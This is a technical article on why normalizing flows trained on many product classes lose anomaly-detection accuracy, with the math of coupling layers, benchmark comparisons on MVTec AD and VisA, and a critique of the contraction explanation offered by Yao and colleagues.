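# Why normalizing flows trained on many classes can assign high likelihood to anomalies

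## Normalizing flows as anomaly detectors

Anomaly detection means finding inputs that differ from normal ones, such as a cracked tile or a circuit board with a bent pin. Defects on a production line are rare and often take new forms, so engineers can seldom collect enough examples to train an ordinary classifier. Instead, they train a model on normal examples alone and flag inputs that differ from them. One way to do this is to estimate each input's likelihood under the distribution of normal data, and normalizing flows are a popular tool for doing so.

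A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network that maps a data point x to a latent vector z of the same size. Training adjusts the map so that the latent vectors follow a simple known distribution (the base distribution), usually the standard Gaussian N(0, I). *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) describes a flow as a base distribution plus a series of bijective (invertible) transformations. The survey *Normalizing Flows* (2019) credits Tabak and Vanden-Eijnden with defining the framework in 2010, and Rezende and Mohamed with popularising it in *Variational Inference with Normalizing Flows* (2015).

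Flow-based detectors do well when each inspects a single kind of product. A flow that covers many kinds can give anomalies likelihoods as high as those of normal inputs. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) named this failure "homogeneous mapping" in *Hierarchical Gaussian Mixture Normalizing Flow Modeling for Unified Anomaly Detection*.

### Density and the change of variables

A probability density measures how much probability lies near a point per unit of length, area or volume. It can exceed 1, for example when a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 0.5 has density 2. In anomaly detection, the likelihood of an input x is the density p(x) that a trained model assigns to it. An anomaly score is any number that should be higher for anomalies than for normal inputs, and the natural choice is the negative log-likelihood, −log p(x).

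A one-dimensional example shows how to get the density of x from the density of z. If x is uniform between 0 and 0.5 and z = 2x, the map stretches the interval to twice its length. The same total probability covers twice the space, so the density drops from 2 to 1. Multiplying the density of z by the stretch factor recovers the density of x, 1 × 2 = 2. For a curved map f, the stretch factor |f′(x)| varies from point to point, but the rule is the same.

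In d dimensions the Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives of z with respect to x, takes the place of f′. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the map expands a small volume around x. In logarithms the change-of-variables formula reads

log p(x) = log p_Z(z) + log |det J|, where z = f(x).

With a Gaussian base, log p_Z(z) is large when z is near the origin. The log-determinant, log |det J|, is positive where the flow expands space and negative where it contracts it. An input can therefore have a high likelihood because its latent vector is near the origin, or because the flow expands strongly around the input.

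### The training loss

For a standard Gaussian base, log p_Z(z) equals −½‖z‖² − (d/2) log 2π. Maximum-likelihood training makes the average log p(x) over the training examples as large as possible, which amounts to minimising

L = average of [ ½‖z‖² − log |det J| ] + (d/2) log 2π.

The constant at the end does not affect training. *Same Same But DifferNet* (Rudolph, Wandt and Rosenhahn, 2020) explains intuitively that the squared norm pulls every latent vector towards zero, while the log-determinant penalises the trivial solution of multiplying everything by a factor close to zero.

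A flow with one parameter shows how the two terms of the loss balance. Suppose the data have mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and let z = ax with a > 0. The average loss, apart from the constant, is ½a²σ² − log a. The −log a term grows without limit as a shrinks towards 0, and the quadratic term dominates as a grows. The minimum is at a = 1/σ, where z has unit variance. For data with σ = 0.1, the best flow expands the data tenfold, and its log-determinant is log 10, about 2.3.

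This loss does not depend on anomalies. Training raises the density on normal examples, and since the total probability is always 1, the density has to fall somewhere else, but not necessarily where the anomalies are.

### Affine coupling layers

A useful flow must be flexible and invertible, and its determinant must be cheap to compute. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio met these demands with the affine coupling layer in *Density estimation using Real NVP* (2016). The layer splits its input into two parts, x1 and x2, and computes

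z1 = x1

z2 = x2 * exp(s(x1)) + t(x1)

where the multiplication is element by element. The scale s and the shift t are the outputs of a small neural network that takes x1 alone as its input.

The layer is easy to invert because x1 passes through unchanged, so z1 = x1. Feeding z1 to the same small network gives the same s and t, and then x2 = (z2 − t(z1)) * exp(−s(z1)). This doesn't require inverting the small network, so the network can be of any kind.

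The determinant is just as easy. The part z1 does not depend on x2 at all, and each element of z2 depends on only one element of x2. The Jacobian is therefore triangular, with ones and the values exp(s) on its diagonal. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so

log |det J| = sum of the elements of s(x1).

The shift t drops out, since moving points without stretching leaves volumes alone. It still affects the loss through ‖z‖².

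Papers use different conventions for s. In *Glow* (2018), s is the multiplier itself, so the log-determinant is the sum of log |s|. *MSFlow* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) defines the layer as a map from latent vector to data, which reverses the sign of s. The log-determinant of the data-to-latent map should then be minus the sum of s, but the printed formula omits the minus sign.

*Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* (2017) explains that a single coupling layer leaves x1 unchanged, so a flow stacks many layers and permutes the elements between them to change which ones are copied. The flow's log-determinant is the sum of the layers' log-determinants. The flow of Yao and colleagues has 12 coupling layers, each followed by a fixed random "soft permutation", a rotation that mixes the channels without changing volumes. *Glow* uses learned linear mixing and a learned scale for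 each channel. These steps change volumes by the same factor for every input, so only the coupling layers make the log-determinant depend on x.

Because s sits in an exponent, s = 10 multiplies an element by about 22,000, so implementations clamp s. Rudolph and colleagues pass the raw network output h through (2α/π) arctan(h/α), which keeps s between −α and α. With their setting of α = 3, one layer can multiply an element by between about 0.05 and 20. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues, 2025) uses limits of ±1.9 and ±2.0 for two other detectors. The clamp limits s for each element in each layer, but the log-determinant sums s over all elements and layers. The flow of Rudolph and colleagues scales all 768 dimensions in each of eight blocks, so its log-determinant can still approach 768 × 3 × 8 = 18,432.

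### From images to feature vectors

Zhou and colleagues note that flows fitted to raw pixels often give anomalous images a higher likelihood than normal ones. Industrial detectors put a frozen feature extractor in front of the flow. The extractor is a network whose weights stay fixed after training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its intermediate layers turn an image into a grid of locations, with a vector of several hundred numbers at each, and the flow models these vectors.

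The best-known detectors differ mainly in how they feed the grid to the flow.

- DifferNet, from Rudolph and colleagues, averages the features over the whole image at three image sizes, joins them into one vector of 768 numbers and produces one score per image.
- CFLOW-AD, which Gudovskiy, Ishizaka and Kozuka (2021) introduced, applies a flow to each location's vector separately and gives the coupling layers a code for the location's position.
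- FastFlow, by Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), uses convolutions to compute s and t, so that it transforms the whole grid at once and neighbouring locations inform each other.
- MSFlow runs three convolutional flows in parallel on grids of different resolution and joins them with a fusion flow, because defects vary greatly in size.

*U-Flow* (Tailanian, Pardo and Musé, 2022) also combines several resolutions, in a single U-shaped flow. All of these methods except DifferNet score each location, then enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the image by interpolation. This produces an anomaly map that shows where the defect is.

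### Full-likelihood and latent-only scores

All these detectors train on the full loss, log-determinant included. Most of them drop the log-determinant when they score a test image.

| Detector | Quantity behind the test score | Log-determinant included? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DifferNet | −log p_Z(z), averaged over transformed copies of the image | No | Rudolph and colleagues |
| CFLOW-AD | log p(x) at each location | Yes | Gudovskiy and colleagues |
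| FastFlow (library version) | mean of z² over the channels | No | Anomalib |
| U-Flow | mean of z² over the channels | No | Tailanian and colleagues |
| MSFlow | ½‖z‖² at each location | No | Zhou and colleagues |
| HGAD, the multi-class detector of Yao and colleagues | log p(x) at each location, combined with a class-related term | Yes | Yao and colleagues |

The FastFlow paper does not make clear whether the anomaly score includes the log-determinant. Yu and colleagues give the full likelihood formula and write that the likelihood can serve as the anomaly score, but they then describe summing probabilities over channels. In the code of Anomalib, a widely available open-source library of anomaly detectors, FastFlow's anomaly map uses only the latent vectors, while its loss subtracts the log-determinant.

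Zhou and colleagues say they omit the log-determinant because a convolutional flow estimates the likelihood of the entire grid, so they cannot calculate a separate determinant for each location. They add that the latent log-density corresponds one-to-one to the full log-likelihood. That would be true if the log-determinant were the same for every input, but in an affine coupling layer it is the sum of s(x1), which changes with x1.

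The two kinds of score can therefore rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Suppose a normal input has ½‖z‖² = 50 and a log-determinant of 100, while an anomaly has ½‖z‖² = 80 and a log-determinant of 140. Without the shared constant, their log-likelihoods are 50 and 60, so the full likelihood ranks the anomaly as more normal. A latent-only score compares 50 with 80 and flags the anomaly. But a latent-only score misses an anomaly that the flow maps near the origin, even if the flow contracts the region around it and the low log-determinant would reveal it.

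Abu Zaid and colleagues proved that ranking by latent norm matches ranking by density when the Jacobian determinant is constant and the base is an isotropic Gaussian. They then tested what happens when the determinant varies, using artificial data from two Gaussians of unequal shape in 2, 8, 32 and 128 dimensions. With affine coupling layers, the latent norm tracked the true density in lower dimensions but not in 128, even though the flow's estimated likelihoods stayed about as good as those of a constant-determinant flow. They chose the data to provoke uneven stretching, and the affine flow was numerically unstable in 128 dimensions, so the experiment shows that the two scores can disagree but is weak evidence of how often they do on real images. The distinction matters when assessing any claim that a flow "assigns high likelihood to anomalies", because a detector's published accuracy may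 not be based on its likelihood.

### AUROC and the benchmarks

Researchers usually evaluate anomaly detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies that a detector detects against the share of normal inputs that it wrongly flags, as the threshold on the score varies. The area equals the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

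Image-level AUROC measures how well the detector separates defective images from sound ones. If a method produces an anomaly map, researchers first reduce the map to one number by taking the maximum, the mean or, in MSFlow, the mean of the highest-scoring pixels. Pixel-level AUROC treats every pixel as a separate case and checks it against a hand-drawn mask of the defect. Large defects dominate that figure because they contain more pixels, so many researchers also report AUPRO, the area under the per-region-overlap curve, which gives each connected defect region equal weight. The two scores can differ widely, as with FastFlow on images of screws, for which Tailanian and colleagues list a pixel-level AUROC of 99.4% and an AUPRO of 67.0%.

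The standard benchmark is MVTec AD, with 5,354 images of ten kinds of object and five textures. The 3,629 training images are free of defects, with 60 to 391 per category. The 1,725 test images include both normal and defective examples, with 73 types of defect. VisA is larger, with 9,621 normal and 1,200 anomalous images in 12 categories. Yao and colleagues consider it harder because some images show several objects and some objects are only roughly aligned.

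Most flow detectors originally used one model per class. Yu and colleagues, for example, train a separate FastFlow on the normal images of each category, and researchers average the per-category AUROCs to score the dataset. On MVTec AD, the published image-level averages range from 94.9% for DifferNet to 99.7% for MSFlow. Careful tuning accounts for part of these high scores. Tailanian and colleagues point out that the FastFlow and CFLOW-AD results used different settings for each category, sometimes including a different number of flow steps. Abu Zaid and colleagues, who did not tune by category, obtained 91.3% for FastFlow, while Yu and colleagues obtained 97.9% with the same ResNet-18 feature extractor. For CFLOW-AD, Abu Zaid and colleagues obtained 72.5%, with a standard deviation of 12.8 points across three runs, compared with a published 98.3%.

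A multi-class model learns from the normal images of all categories together and then has to find anomalies in each category without further adjustment. This saves a factory with many products the labour and computation of training and maintaining a model for each one. Researchers still compute AUROC within each category before averaging, so a model's score doesn't suffer if its likelihoods are higher for bottles than for cables. The score falls only when the model fails to separate good items from defective ones within a category. Using a single alarm threshold for all products would be a harder test.

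## What happens when one flow is trained on many classes

Yao and colleagues came across the failure when they trained a single flow, FastFlow, on the normal images of all 15 MVTec AD categories. They scored the test images by log-likelihood and measured AUROC every ten epochs (passes through the training images). After a period of training, the AUROC dropped severely, while the training loss kept falling and the log-likelihoods became very large.

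As the loss falls, the flow assigns higher likelihoods to the normal images it trains on. The likelihoods of defective images rose as well, so detection did not improve. The log-likelihood histograms of normal and anomalous test images cover much the same range, so no threshold separates them well. In *Supplementaries of Hierarchical Gaussian Mixture Normalizing Flow Modeling for Unified Anomaly Detection*, Yao, Li and colleagues plotted the same histograms for each of the 15 categories and again described a high overlap.

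These plots don't establish a "homogeneous mapping". The term refers to latent vectors, which Yao and colleagues believe end up close together for all inputs because the coupling layers shrink whatever passes through them. The histograms show log-likelihoods, which also include the log-determinant, so two inputs can have the same log-likelihood even if their latent vectors are far apart. The experiment therefore shows that the likelihoods overlap while the loss falls, but not where the latent vectors lie.

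### How much accuracy the flows lose on MVTec AD

Yao and colleagues also trained public implementations of FastFlow and CFLOW-AD on all classes of a dataset at once. On MVTec AD, the image-level AUROC was 91.8% for FastFlow and 89.0% for CFLOW-AD. The supplement lists 99.4% and 98.3% with one model per category. For FastFlow, this means that a normal image got a higher anomaly score than a defective one in 0.6% of normal-defective pairs with separate models and in 8.2% with a shared model.

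Other detectors designed for a single class lost about as much. PaDiM, which fits a Gaussian to the features at each image location, fell from 95.5% to 84.2%. DRAEM, which learns from synthetic defects, fell from 98.0% to 88.1%. On MVTec AD alone, then, shared training does not degrade flows unusually, and Yao and colleagues remark that flows degrade less than reconstruction-based methods such as DRAEM.

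The size of the drop varied widely between categories. The shared FastFlow still scored 100% on bottles, but fell from 97.8% to 76.8% on screws. CFLOW-AD fell from 99.7% to 59.5% on screws and lost 23.8 points on capsules and 19.6 on cables. On average, it lost 13.7 points on the ten object categories and 0.4 on the five textures, such as carpet and wood. FastFlow lost 8.1 points on objects and 6.3 on textures, so a large gap between objects and textures is not a general property of flows.

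### Does the damage grow with the number of classes?

Yao and colleagues repeated the comparison on three more datasets: BTAD, which has three industrial products; MVTec3D-RGB, the colour photographs from a 3D inspection dataset; and VisA. They then merged all four datasets into a 40-class set called Union. The table gives their image-level AUROCs in percent, with one model per dataset. It includes two detectors that are not flows, PaDiM and UniAD. UniAD is a transformer designed for many classes that learns to reconstruct normal features. The averages are calculated from the four rows above them.

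| Test set | Classes | FastFlow | CFLOW-AD | PaDiM | UniAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTAD | 3 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 94.0 |
| MVTec3D-RGB | 10 | 67.9 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 77.5 |
| VisA | 12 | 77.2 | 88.0 | 86.8 | 92.8 |
| MVTec AD | 15 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 96.5 |
| Average of the four, weighted by classes | 40 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 84.0 | 90.5 |
| One model for the union | 40 | 57.2 | 55.7 | 79.0 | 86.9 |

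FastFlow's scores on the four separate datasets do not track the number of classes. It does almost as well on 15 classes as on three, and much worse on the ten classes of MVTec3D-RGB. That dataset is hard for every method in the table, which suggests that the images themselves explain much of the low score. The supplement gives one-model-per-class results only for MVTec AD, so there is no way to tell how much of each score on the other three datasets reflects the shared training.

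The union allows a better comparison, because its categories are the same ones the four separate models handled. If its AUROC is an average over classes, as is usual, then moving from four models to one lowered FastFlow's AUROC by 24 points and CFLOW-AD's by 29. PaDiM's fell by five points and UniAD's by about four. DRAEM, the worst affected of the other methods, fell about 18 points, from a weighted average of 84.0% to 66.4%. Both flows ended close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their pixel-level AUROCs, which had been 90% or above on each separate dataset, fell to 78.8% for FastFlow and 82.9% for CFLOW-AD.

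This is the strongest evidence that flows have a particular problem with many classes, but it is one experiment, and merging the datasets changed more than the number of classes. The union has roughly 17,000 training images against 3,629 in MVTec AD, so training for the same number of epochs would mean almost five times as many updates. If detection gets worse as training goes on, as it did in the FastFlow run, the extra updates could cause some of the decline that appears to come from the extra classes. Model size is a less likely cause, because Yao and colleagues' own detector uses the same flow architecture as CFLOW-AD, with added class centres, and scored 93.5% on the union.

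None of the papers discussed here includes an experiment that isolates the effect of the number of classes. Such an experiment would train the same flow on 5, 10, 20 and 40 categories, hold the number of updates fixed, and score the same few categories each time.

### Results from other groups

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) independently tested CFLOW-AD in *A Comprehensive Library for Benchmarking Multi-class Visual Anomaly Detection*. They ran 16 detectors on many datasets with the same image size and training lengths, and reported final-epoch results. After 100 epochs, CFLOW-AD scored 91.6% on MVTec AD, 86.5% on VisA, 73.1% on the colour images of MVTec 3D and 91.2% on BTAD. All four scores are within three points of those Yao and colleagues obtained, so the multi-class figures for this flow seem reliable. However, Yao and colleagues describe a dramatic drop, while Zhang and colleagues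 list CFLOW-AD among the single-class methods that also perform well with many classes.

Their benchmark also shows that not every flow declines late in training. Between 100 and 300 epochs, CFLOW-AD's AUROC rose slightly, to 92.7% on MVTec AD and 87.2% on VisA, and Zhang and colleagues class it among the slow-converging methods. It may have peaked between those two checkpoints, but there is no sign of the severe drop that Yao and colleagues saw with FastFlow. PyramidFlow, a detector that combines a flow with latent templates, fell from 70.2% to 66.2% on MVTec AD over the same period but rose from 58.2% to 69.0% on VisA.

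On Real-IAD, a dataset with 30 classes and 36,465 training images, CFLOW-AD scored 77.0%, compared with 83.1% for UniAD and 89.4% for the best method. The flow's result is weak but well above chance, even though Real-IAD has about twice as many training images as the union and three quarters as many classes. A large number of classes is therefore not enough to cause a collapse like the one on the union. The union's mixture of four datasets, with their different cameras and backgrounds, may also contribute to the collapse, or the difference may come from the training settings.

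MSFlow had the smallest losses. *VQ-Flow* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024), from the group that developed MSFlow, reports that one MSFlow model trained on all of MVTec AD scored 97.3%, against 99.7% with one model per category. On VisA, its score fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, but its pixel-level AUROC rose from 97.8% to 98.3%. Most MVTec AD categories lost less than three points, but cables lost 9.8 and screws 7.2.

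The same detector, MSFlow, did much worse on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as ships, cats and trucks. Zhou and colleagues treated five classes as normal and the other five as anomalies, in four different splits. MSFlow scored between 66.4% and 72.9%, with a mean of 69.1%. Unlike in defect detection, the anomalies are undamaged objects of another kind. The task is also hard for detectors without flows. FCDD, a one-class method, scored 78.9% with five normal classes and 95.0% with one. MKD, in which one network learns to imitate another, scored 72.1% with five and 87.2% with one. Zhou and colleagues give no figure for MSFlow with a single normal class, so it is unclear how much of its poor performance comes from having several.

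The most striking failures come from CS-Flow, a later detector by the group behind DifferNet, which processes several image scales together. Gao (2025), in *Learning to Detect Multi-class Anomalies with Just One Normal Image Prompt*, used the Anomalib code to train it on all categories of each dataset, with images of 224 × 224 pixels. It averaged 81.4% on MVTec AD, 75.8% on VisA and 91.8% on BTAD. The following table compares its results on some MVTec AD categories with those of the other three flows, all with one model for the 15 categories.

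| Category | FastFlow (Yao and colleagues) | CFLOW-AD (Yao and colleagues) | MSFlow (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) | CS-Flow (Gao) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 100 | 98.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Tile | 99.2 | 97.9 | 99.3 | 98.0 |
| Leather | 93.7 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Transistor | 85.7 | 86.7 | 95.2 | 63.2 |
| Toothbrush | 86.1 | 78.0 | 97.2 | 75.0 |
| Screw | 76.8 | 59.5 | 90.6 | 65.3 |
| Pill | 90.4 | 88.0 | 96.9 | 40.6 |
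| Cable | 90.9 | 80.4 | 89.7 | 40.2 |
| Mean of all 15 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 97.3 | 81.4 |

CS-Flow's AUROC is below chance for cables and pills. Its 40.2% on cables means that, given a random defective cable and a random sound one, it rates the defective one as more normal about 60% of the time. On a type of macaroni in VisA, the AUROC was 26.4%. If the scores for defective and sound products simply overlapped, the AUROC would be about 50%, so here the ranking has partly reversed, and defects tend to be scored as more normal than sound products. Gao reports a single figure per category, with no repeated runs and no one-model-per-class results for CS-Flow, so the exact values deserve little weight. Still, the same model scored 100% on bottles and leather, which makes a general fault in the code or the training unlikely.

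The same categories tend to be easy for all four flows. They all still do well on bottles and tiles after shared training, but badly on screws. Gao notes that the screws vary a lot in position from image to image, whereas most MVTec AD categories are roughly aligned. A model trained on a single product can learn that variation in detail, but a shared model has to fit it alongside 14 other products.

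### Differences between the experiments

Every flow with both single-category and multi-category results on MVTec AD is less accurate when trained on all 15 categories. The drop ranges from 2.4 points for MSFlow to 9.3 for CFLOW-AD, and some of that variation probably has little to do with the flows.

Reported scores vary partly because of the feature extractor. PatchCore, which stores normal features in a memory bank and needs no training, scored 98.8% on multi-class MVTec AD in the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, 96.4% in the VQ-Flow comparison and 89.8% in Gao's. Since PatchCore trains no network, the nine-point gap must come from the features, the image size or other settings. Zhou and colleagues used 384 × 384 images and ConvNeXt-B, a larger and newer extractor than most of the others. Their multi-class detector improved from 96.4% to 99.5% when they replaced a small extractor with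 ConvNeXt-B, which may also have contributed to MSFlow's good multi-class result.

The one-model-per-class figures are also open to question. Yao and colleagues list 98.3% for CFLOW-AD, the same average its designers published after choosing settings separately for each category. If Yao and colleagues copied that figure, they compared models tuned for each category with a shared model that could not be tuned that way, and part of the drop would come from using the same settings for every category.

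When training stops matters most, because Yao and colleagues saw FastFlow do well and then deteriorate. Their supplement lists 400 training epochs for FastFlow and 200 for CFLOW-AD, but they do not say whether the AUROCs in their comparison come from the last epoch or the best one. Zhang and colleagues complain that most researchers report the best epoch. If Yao and colleagues did so, the 91.8% for FastFlow would be its score before the decline and would understate the damage. None of the other three multi-class comparisons includes FastFlow, so the evidence that its loss and AUROC fall together comes from one group's run. SimpleNet, a detector that is not a flow, shows a similar late decline in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, from 95.4% after 100 epochs to 79.2% after 300.

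Some of these scores may also not be likelihoods. Yao and colleagues used log-likelihoods for the training run, but for the dataset comparison they relied on public implementations, which may score with the latent vectors alone, as Anomalib's FastFlow does. MSFlow always scores this way. Its small drops in detection performance therefore show that the latent vectors remained useful for detection, but the full likelihood could still have become much less useful.

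A direct test would need measurements from inside the networks. Yao and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Gao all report detection scores, but none reports the values of s and t in a trained multi-class flow, or how the loss divides between the squared norm and the log-determinant. The fall in total loss alone does not show which term was driving it.

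## Can a coupling layer collapse by shrinking its input or leaving it unchanged?

Yao and colleagues used the formula of a single coupling layer to propose an explanation of what s and t do in a multi-class flow. They call this a "rough analysis". Their remedy, a base distribution with a separate centre for each class, is based partly on it.

Yao and colleagues start from the idea that the features of 15 products form many separate clusters, which a flow with a single Gaussian as its base distribution has to merge. They suggest that the network may do this by concentrating on what all classes share, such as correlations between neighbouring pixels, and suppressing the finer detail that distinguishes normal features from anomalous ones. With the coupling-layer argument, they try to show how this suppression could happen inside the network.

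### The argument step by step

The argument has four steps:

1. Training pushes the latent vectors of every class towards the same Gaussian, so the model has no need to tell the classes apart.
2. The small network in the coupling layer is therefore likely to output a very negative s (tending to −∞) and a t close to zero, whatever its input.
3. The transformed half, z2 = x2 * exp(s) + t, is then close to zero. The next layer receives values near zero and outputs values near zero, and so on through the flow.
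4. Anomalies pass through the same layers and also end up near the origin, where the Gaussian is densest, so the flow cannot detect them.

A layer that behaves this way is the contracting solution. Yao and colleagues argue that contraction would be harder if each class had its own centre, because s and t would then have to depend on the input.

Step 1 is true, but it also applies to a flow trained on one product. If a single Gaussian target were enough to cause contraction, single-class flows would contract too, yet they detect anomalies accurately. Latent vectors packed around zero also fit the target N(0, I) badly, because each of its coordinates has variance 1.

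Step 3 also has gaps. A coupling layer copies x1, so it can shrink only half of the vector, and a later layer has to shrink the other half. A layer that receives an input near zero outputs roughly t(0), which need not be zero because the small network can set it to any value. If s(0) is large, the layer also magnifies the remaining differences between inputs.

The argument mainly depends on step 2, which concerns the loss and can be checked by calculation.

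### The scale that minimises the loss

Consider one element of x2, and suppose that the small network can output any s and t for a given x1. The element contributes ½z2² − s to the loss. For a fixed s, the average of z2² is smallest when t cancels the part of x2 that x1 predicts:

t = −exp(s) * E[x2 | x1],

where E[x2 | x1] is the average of x2 among inputs with the same x1. This leaves the unpredictable remainder, multiplied by exp(s). If the remainder has variance v, the average loss from this element is

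ℓ(s) = ½ v exp(2s) − s.

The derivative, v exp(2s) − 1, is zero at

s = −½ log v.

The second derivative is always positive, so this is the only minimum. As in the flow with one parameter, the best scale gives the latent element a variance of exactly 1. If the remainder has variance 100, the best s is −2.3, a tenfold contraction. Contraction is therefore normal in a good fit when an element varies a lot, but it stops improving the fit once the latent variance reaches 1.

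As s tends to −∞, the first term of ℓ(s) shrinks towards zero and the second, −s, grows without limit, so the log-likelihood goes to −∞. Setting t to zero, as in step 2, replaces v with the average of x2² given x1, but the log-likelihood still goes to −∞ and the best s is still finite.

The loss penalizes expanding too much more than contracting too much. Expanding an element e times (about 2.7 times) too much raises the loss by 2.19 nats (units of log-likelihood with natural logarithms), while contracting it e times too much raises the loss by 0.57. When the same value of s applies to inputs with different variances, the inputs with the largest variance therefore influence it most. This gives a flow a reason to contract moderately, but not without limit.

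*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) draws the opposite conclusion to step 2 from the same loss. The log-determinant encourages the flow to output high values of s, but the flow can do this without producing large latent vectors only if t accurately cancels x2. Yao and colleagues cite the paper to support the general idea about shared characteristics, but it describes a layer that predicts x2 and expands the remainder.

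### Three solutions compared

An example with two numbers per input shows how much these solutions differ. Let x1 follow N(0, 1), and let x2 equal x1 plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Normal inputs lie in a narrow band along the diagonal. The point (0, 0) is typical, but (0, 1) is an anomaly because x2 is too far from x1, even though each value is ordinary on its own.

With one coupling layer and a standard Gaussian base, the log-likelihood is −log 2π − ½(x1² + z2²) + s. The table compares three settings of the layer. In the near-identity solution, s and t are zero and the layer leaves its input unchanged. In the predict-and-expand solution, t cancels the part of x2 that can be predicted from x1, and a large s expands the small remainder.

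| Solution | s | t | Mean log-likelihood of normal inputs | log p(0, 0) | log p(0, 1) | Normal inputs rated less likely than (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identity | 0 | 0 | −2.84 | −1.84 | −2.34 | 48% |
| Contracting | −5 | 0 | −7.34 | −6.84 | −6.84 | 99.5% |
| Predict-and-expand | 2.30 | −10 * x1 | −0.54 | 0.46 | −49.5 | almost none |

The contracting solution behaves as Yao and colleagues describe in one respect. It sends (0, 0) and (0, 1) to nearly the same latent vector, with z2 = 0 for one and 0.0067 for the other, and their log-likelihoods differ by only 0.00002. It is a very poor detector, since it assigns almost every normal input a lower likelihood than the anomaly. But it also has by far the worst training loss, and training that started from the near-identity solution would have to raise the loss by 4.5 nats to reach it.

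The predict-and-expand solution gives the data's true density, so no model can have a higher average likelihood on normal inputs. It is also the only one of the three that clearly detects the anomaly. For a single layer that can represent the relation between x1 and x2, lower loss therefore goes with better detection, and the failure on many classes must have another cause.

The same formula can be used to check real flows. The log-density of a standard Gaussian is at most −0.92 per dimension, at the origin. A flow's log-likelihood can therefore exceed −0.92 per dimension only if the log-determinant is positive, meaning that the flow expands space around the input. In the FastFlow run of Yao and colleagues, the log-likelihoods became very large, whereas overall contraction would have made them smaller.

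### Why maximum likelihood excludes collapse to a point

The calculation above covers one layer, but Yao and colleagues think their argument extends to many. Abu Zaid and colleagues set out a more general result by comparing flows with Deep SVDD, a detector that can collapse. Deep SVDD trains an ordinary network to map normal inputs close to a fixed centre c. An input's anomaly score is the squared distance of its output from c, and the training loss is the average of these scores plus a penalty on large weights. A network that maps every input to c gives every input a score of zero, so it detects nothing. Users guard against this by restricting the network, for example by removing its bias terms, so that it cannot easily output a constant.

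Abu Zaid and colleagues considered flows whose Jacobian determinant is the same for every input, with a Gaussian of variance ½ around c as the base. They proved that the maximum-likelihood loss of such a flow is

average of ‖z − c‖² − log |det J|,

up to a constant. This is the Deep SVDD loss with the log-determinant in place of the weight penalty. If the flow shrinks all d dimensions by a factor a, the log-determinant changes by d log a, which tends to −∞ as a approaches zero. The loss then grows without limit, so collapse cannot be a minimum.

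For flows in general, including those with affine coupling layers, they rely on a well-known identity. If p_X is the true density of the normal data, then

average log-likelihood = average of log p_X(x) − KL,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the latent vectors and the base distribution. This divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Training cannot change the first term, so raising the likelihood is the same as bringing the latent vectors closer to the full base distribution. It becomes infinite as the latent vectors collapse to a point. In the example above, the divergence is about 6.8 nats for the contracting solution, 2.3 for the near-identity solution and zero for the predict-and-expand solution.

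Deep SVDD also permits a subtler failure, in which less likely inputs end up closer to the centre than more likely ones. Abu Zaid and colleagues constructed maps that place each input x at a distance 1/(α‖x‖) from the centre. For standard Gaussian data in d > 2 dimensions, the average squared distance is 1/(α²(d − 2)), which approaches zero as α grows, even though the inputs are ranked in exactly the wrong order. An invertible version of this map sends x to x/(α‖x‖²), and its log-determinant is −d log α − 2d log ‖x‖. A large α, which makes the Deep SVDD loss small, therefore subtracts d log α nats from a flow's log-likelihood through the log-determinant.

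The identity covers only the latent vectors of normal inputs, so a flow whose normal latent vectors match the Gaussian perfectly can still send some anomalies near the origin. Maximum likelihood therefore rules out the cause Yao and colleagues proposed, but not the overlap they observed.

### How far a real flow could contract

The clamp on s limits how far a flow can contract its input. Yao and colleagues don't state their limit, but Anomalib uses 1.9 for CFLOW-AD, which has the same architecture. Each of the 12 coupling layers in Yao and colleagues' model transforms half of the elements, so an element is transformed about six times. With a limit of 1.9, six layers could shrink it to no less than e^−11.4, or about one ninety-thousandth, of its size.

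Shrinking the elements this much would certainly be enough to hide a defect, but it would lower the log-determinant by 11.4 nats per element. An element with variance 1 contributes only ½ nat to the squared-norm term on average, so shrinking it to zero would still reduce the log-likelihood by about 10.9 nats, and the flow would take this loss on each of several hundred elements. Yao and colleagues also rescale the elements by a fixed constant after each layer, which doesn't reduce the likelihood penalty for further contraction.

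### Can the argument be rescued?

One possible defence is that many detectors score test images without the log-determinant. Anomalib's version of FastFlow, for example, computes its anomaly map from the exponential of −½ times the mean of z². A contracted flow would do badly with this score, because after six maximal contractions the exponent would be around −10^−10, and in 32-bit arithmetic its exponential rounds to exactly 1 for both normal and anomalous inputs. Milder, uniform shrinkage would do no harm, since multiplying every latent vector by the same factor leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

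This explains how contraction could ruin detection, but not why training would produce it, because the training loss subtracts the log-determinant. It also doesn't match the score Yao and colleagues describe, 1 − p(x), where p(x) includes the log-determinant.

A flow could also contract some directions and expand others, leaving the total log-determinant high. Trained flows do this, because each element has its own best scale. However, the loss is a sum over elements, so the flow can benefit from expanding one element whether or not it contracts another, and it gains nothing by reducing an element's variance below 1. The remaining contraction is along directions in which normal data vary widely. The flow shrinks a direction with variance 100 tenfold, so a defect that moves a feature by 5 along it moves the latent vector by only 0.5. Pooling several classes can create such directions.

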